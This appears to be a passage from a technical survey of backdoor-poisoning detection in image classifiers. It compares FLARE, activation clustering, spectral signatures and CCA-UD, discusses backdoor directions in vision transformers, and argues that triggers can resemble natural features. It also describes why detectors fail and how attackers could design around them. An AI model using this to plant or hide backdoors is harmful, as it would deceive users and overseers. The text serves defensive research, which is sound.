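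1. Convert every number in a feature map (one filter's output across the image) into a likelihood, using the mean and variance that the network stores for normalisation.
2. Keep the least likely value from each feature map, and join these values across all layers.
3. Reduce the dimension with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring samples together, and split the whole training set into two clusters by density.
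4. If the clean images do not hold together as one cluster, drop the last layer and try again.
5. Flag the cluster that persists over the wider range of densities, since images with a common trigger should resemble one another closely.

The usual advice is to use late layers, which suit a defender who cleans one label at a time. FLARE clusters all labels together, so it drops the last layers because they separate the clean classes from one another. In one test, dropping them reduced the false positive rate from 20% to zero.

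PCA may cause some of the variation between layers. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) reports that UMAP separated poisoned from clean samples well in every layer. But each trigger had only one target class, so this finding does not contradict the results for harder all-to-all attacks.

### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

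Vision transformers divide an image into patches, represent each as a token, and often add a summary token used to predict the label. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trigger corresponds to a single direction in these networks in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger, so their method is for studying backdoors rather than defending against them.

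They recorded the activations of the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the tokens of clean images at a well-chosen layer sent 94% of them to the target class. They also removed the direction from the network altogether. If r̂ is the average difference scaled to length one, this means replacing each weight matrix W that contributes to the tokens with

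W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Across 33 models and three image sets, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

The layer at which the direction took effect again depended on the attack. Adding the direction to the summary token alone did little in early layers, but its effect rose sharply over two or three later ones. For one trigger that differs from image to image, the rise came around the fifth or sixth of 12 layers on all three image sets. Subtle triggers generally reached the summary token in earlier layers than fixed patches.

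A linear transform could therefore isolate these triggers in principle, but PCA or ICA might not find the right direction. Subtracting two versions of the same image cancels its ordinary content, but a defender has a class of different images, and the variation between them may be much larger than the effect of the trigger. Citing the 2025 edition of BackdoorBench, Karayalçin and colleagues also note that defences designed for convolutional networks perform significantly worse on vision transformers.

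### Wide and compact networks

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, trained several networks on the same poisoned data. They added 500 to 600 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, so that 9% to 11% of the class was poisoned. The six triggers included a faint chessboard pattern and four altered pixels. A wide ResNet had up to 512 filters per layer and a compact one had up to 64. Their accuracies on clean images were about 92% and 91%, and every attack worked at least 86% of the time on both.

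In plots of the first two principal components of the last hidden layer, the groups separated clearly in the wide ResNet but mostly overlapped in the compact ResNet and in MobileNetV2. The table shows average results for six attacks that used images from three source classes.

| Network | Spectral signatures, poison caught | Clean images flagged | Activation clustering, poison caught | Clean images flagged |
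|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 91% | 9% | 93% | 5% |
| DenseNet | 65% | 13% | 75% | 23% |
| Compact ResNet | 48% | 15% | 75% | 29% |
| MobileNetV2 | 30% | 17% | 65% | 25% |

Xiang and colleagues helped both defences by giving them the target class. Spectral signatures removed 1,000 images from that class. Removing 1,000 at random would catch about 18% of the poisoned images, but on MobileNetV2 spectral signatures caught less than 8% for three of the six triggers. The poisoned images with those triggers must have been closer to the class mean along the first principal component than most clean images.

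The compact network's activations still differed between poisoned and clean images, even though the two groups overlapped on the leading principal components. Xiang and colleagues also tested cluster impurity, an earlier method of theirs that fits several Gaussian clusters, each with its own covariance matrix, to all the activation coordinates. It then blurs the images and flags any cluster in which many predicted labels change. On the compact ResNet, it caught at least 93% of the poisoned images in 15 of 18 attacks, and in ten of those it flagged at most 2.2% of the clean images. A full covariance matrix accounts for the spread in every direction, as whitening does, so whitening might help on compact networks too.

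Cluster impurity found nothing on the wide ResNet. A covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has 131,328 distinct entries, compared with 2,080 for 64 coordinates, and the class had only about 5,500 images. As a result, the statistical criterion for choosing the number of clusters always gave one.

Xiang and colleagues point out that the network used to inspect the data can have a different design from the final one, so a defender could clean the data with a wide ResNet and then train a compact network on the cleaned data.

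The threshold for deciding whether a class contains poison also depends on the network. Chen and colleagues suggested a silhouette score threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Xiang and colleagues found that the highest score for any class was 0.52 in the wide ResNet and 0.29 in the compact one. They used PCA for activation clustering and did not mention whitening, which may explain part of the difference from Chen and colleagues' range. When they raised the threshold to 0.52 to avoid false alarms, the method missed more than half of the attacks on the wide ResNet, even though its clusters were mostly good.

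### Attacks with many target classes

Hou and colleagues compared FLARE with activation clustering using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. The blended trigger is a faint picture mixed into the entire image.

| Trigger | Labels | Activation clustering, poison caught | Clean images flagged | FLARE, poison caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | All-to-one | 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
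| Sticker | All-to-all | 0.04% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sticker | Untargeted | 0.7% | 9.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Blended | All-to-one | 0% | 6.1% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Blended | All-to-all | 0% | 10.0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Blended | Untargeted | 0% | 10.0% | 99.4% | 0.03% |
| Warping | All-to-one | 90.4% | 0% | 98.1% | 0% |
| Warping | All-to-all | 0% | 10.0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Warping | Untargeted | 0.3% | 9.9% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

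In 2018, activation clustering found nearly all the poisoned samples among handwritten digits when all ten classes were targets and 10% of each class was poisoned. The all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 poison about the same share of each class, so neither the number of targets nor the amount of poison explains the failure on CIFAR-10 by itself.

Overlap between the clean and poisoned groups also cannot explain such complete failures. In the all-to-all and untargeted attacks, every class contained about 500 poisoned images. Flagging 10% of the images at random would have caught about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned ones, but activation clustering caught two in the all-to-all sticker attack. The poisoned images must have stayed together in the clusters that the method did not flag. The activations therefore did contain information about the trigger, but the method chose the wrong clusters to flag.

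Activation clustering also caught none of the poison in a label-consistent attack, but that test provides little evidence about separation because the target class appears to have contained no clean images. The poisoned images in such an attack all come from the target class, and the 10% of the training set that was poisoned amounts to 5,000 images, the size of an entire class. The network's accuracy also fell from 94% to 84%, as it would if the network no longer recognised ordinary images of one class in ten.

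FLARE also did well on Tiny ImageNet, catching at least 93.7% of the poisoned samples in every attack, while activation clustering caught at most 62%. However, FLARE's false positive rate depends on its setting for how firmly the clean cluster must hold together. Raising this setting from the default of 0.02 to 0.05 increased the false positive rate from zero to 41% in the all-to-all sticker attack and to 34% in the label-consistent attack.

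### Rare poison and faint triggers

Guo and colleagues varied the fraction of poisoned samples in the target class. Their detector, CCA-UD, reduces the activations of each class to two dimensions with UMAP and groups them by density, so it doesn't assume two clusters. It then tests each cluster.

1. Subtract the mean activation of trusted samples in the class from the mean of the cluster.
2. Add the difference to the activations of trusted samples from other classes.
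3. Let the rest of the network classify the results.
4. Flag the cluster if the share that now gets the label of the class under inspection reaches a threshold, which the defender sets using trusted samples. It was only 2% on CIFAR-10 and 5% in a face recognition test.

This resembles the experiment that added a backdoor direction to clean images in vision transformers, but here the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The next table shows results on handwritten digits with a faint brightness gradient as the trigger, and its last four columns give true positive rates. SCAn and Beatrix are earlier detectors that rely on trusted samples. SCAn uses them to estimate the variation within classes, then tests whether a class contains one group or two. Beatrix compares products of pairs of coordinates with those of the trusted samples.

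| Poison fraction | Activation clustering, AUROC | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.593 | 5.0% | 22.2% | 42.3% | 87.1% |
| 5.0% | 0.593 | 9.0% | 30.0% | 55.2% | 91.4% |
| 9.6% | 0.786 | 40.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| 13.4% | 0.962 | 79.8% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 0.995 | 99.2% | 100% | 78.1% | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0.999 | 0% | 100% | 83.4% | 100% |
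| 55.0% | 0.002 | 0% | 0.6% | 87.3% | 100% |

False positive rates were at most 5%, except that SCAn flagged all the clean samples at 55%.

Activation clustering fails in three ways here. With little poison, two-means often splits the clean digits instead of isolating the poisoned ones. The averages of 40% and 80%, with almost no false positives, suggest that it worked nearly perfectly for about four of the ten target digits in the first case and eight in the second, and missed the poison in the rest. This fits the earlier calculation that two-means needs a larger shift when the poison is rarer. At 35.9% poison, the clusters separate poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly, but the smaller one exceeds the size threshold, so the method flags nothing. At 55% poison, the poisoned samples are the majority, so the method treats the clean ones as suspect.

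The later detectors also perform poorly in some settings. On pictures of clothing, where the layer had 9,216 coordinates, Beatrix had an average AUROC of 0.519, compared with 0.900 for activation clustering and 0.997 for CCA-UD. SCAn performed badly on CIFAR-10 images with a warping trigger, while CCA-UD had an AUROC close to 1 at every poison fraction tested. Guo and colleagues, who developed CCA-UD, ran these tests themselves. CCA-UD also needs trusted samples, which activation clustering does not.

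The comparison does not include spectral signatures, a method that also failed on rare poison when Hayase and colleagues tested it. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method uses trusted samples, like CCA-UD. It detected nearly all the poison in their own tests.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients instead of the activations themselves. These gradients measure how a small change in each coordinate of the activation would change the score of the sample's label. Yuan, Wei and colleagues reason that a network may give poisoned and clean samples similar activations because they need the same label, while the gradients still point in different directions. On CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, the gradients of the target class were spread over a wider range of angles than those of clean classes, and the poisoned and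 clean samples formed separate arcs.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on ten attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned, or 5% when the labels were correct. They report that it outperformed existing activation-based detection methods, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. The method needs at least one trusted sample per class, and they used ten.

### Backdoors and natural features

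*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can recognise backdoors in general. Robust statistical methods can separate outliers from clean data because they assume something about the clean data, such as Gaussian-like tails. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and the paper argues that without one, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

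In one example from ImageNet, hats were pasted onto some pictures of cats and the labels were left unchanged. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify a picture as "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The poisoned pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labeled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

A backdoor can exist without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers similarly tends to make CIFAR-10 networks label an image "deer". An attacker could exploit either feature without touching the training data. An attacker's hat differs from an ordinary one in who put it there and why, which the image does not show. ICA on language models has the same problem with its components for ordinary words.

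Every detector depends on assumptions about the data or the attack and can fail when they are false. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned activations are separable from clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean samples. Attackers who know what a detector assumes can design attacks that weaken it.

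The argument rules out a detector for every conceivable backdoor, but a detector for a stated kind of attack can still be useful. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves propose one, based on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a given feature, let g(k) be the network's average output on samples with that feature when exactly k training samples have it. The output could be the margin by which the correct label wins. The strength of the feature is then

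s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more training sample with the feature. A backdoor that works with few poisoned samples must have a large effect per sample. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first. Measuring strength directly is expensive. To illustrate the idea with a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector uses a cheaper approximation, which they report is effective against a range of standard attacks.

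Labels can also resolve some cases that activations cannot. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit is an error regardless of who added it to the dataset. Exclusionary reclassification can therefore justify removing it without deciding whether the sticker is a natural feature, although the test would not help with the hats.

False alarms about natural features can sometimes be useful. CCA-UD might flag a cluster of cats in hats from a clean data set if adding the cluster's shift made the network label enough other animals as cats. The defender might then have found a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

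Once the assumption is stated, a defender can test it by adding a known trigger to a copy of the data, training the inspection network on that copy, and measuring how much of the poison the detector finds at the chosen layer. If the detector does badly, that is enough to reject the combination of layer, network and detector. A good result applies only to triggers and poison fractions like those in the test.
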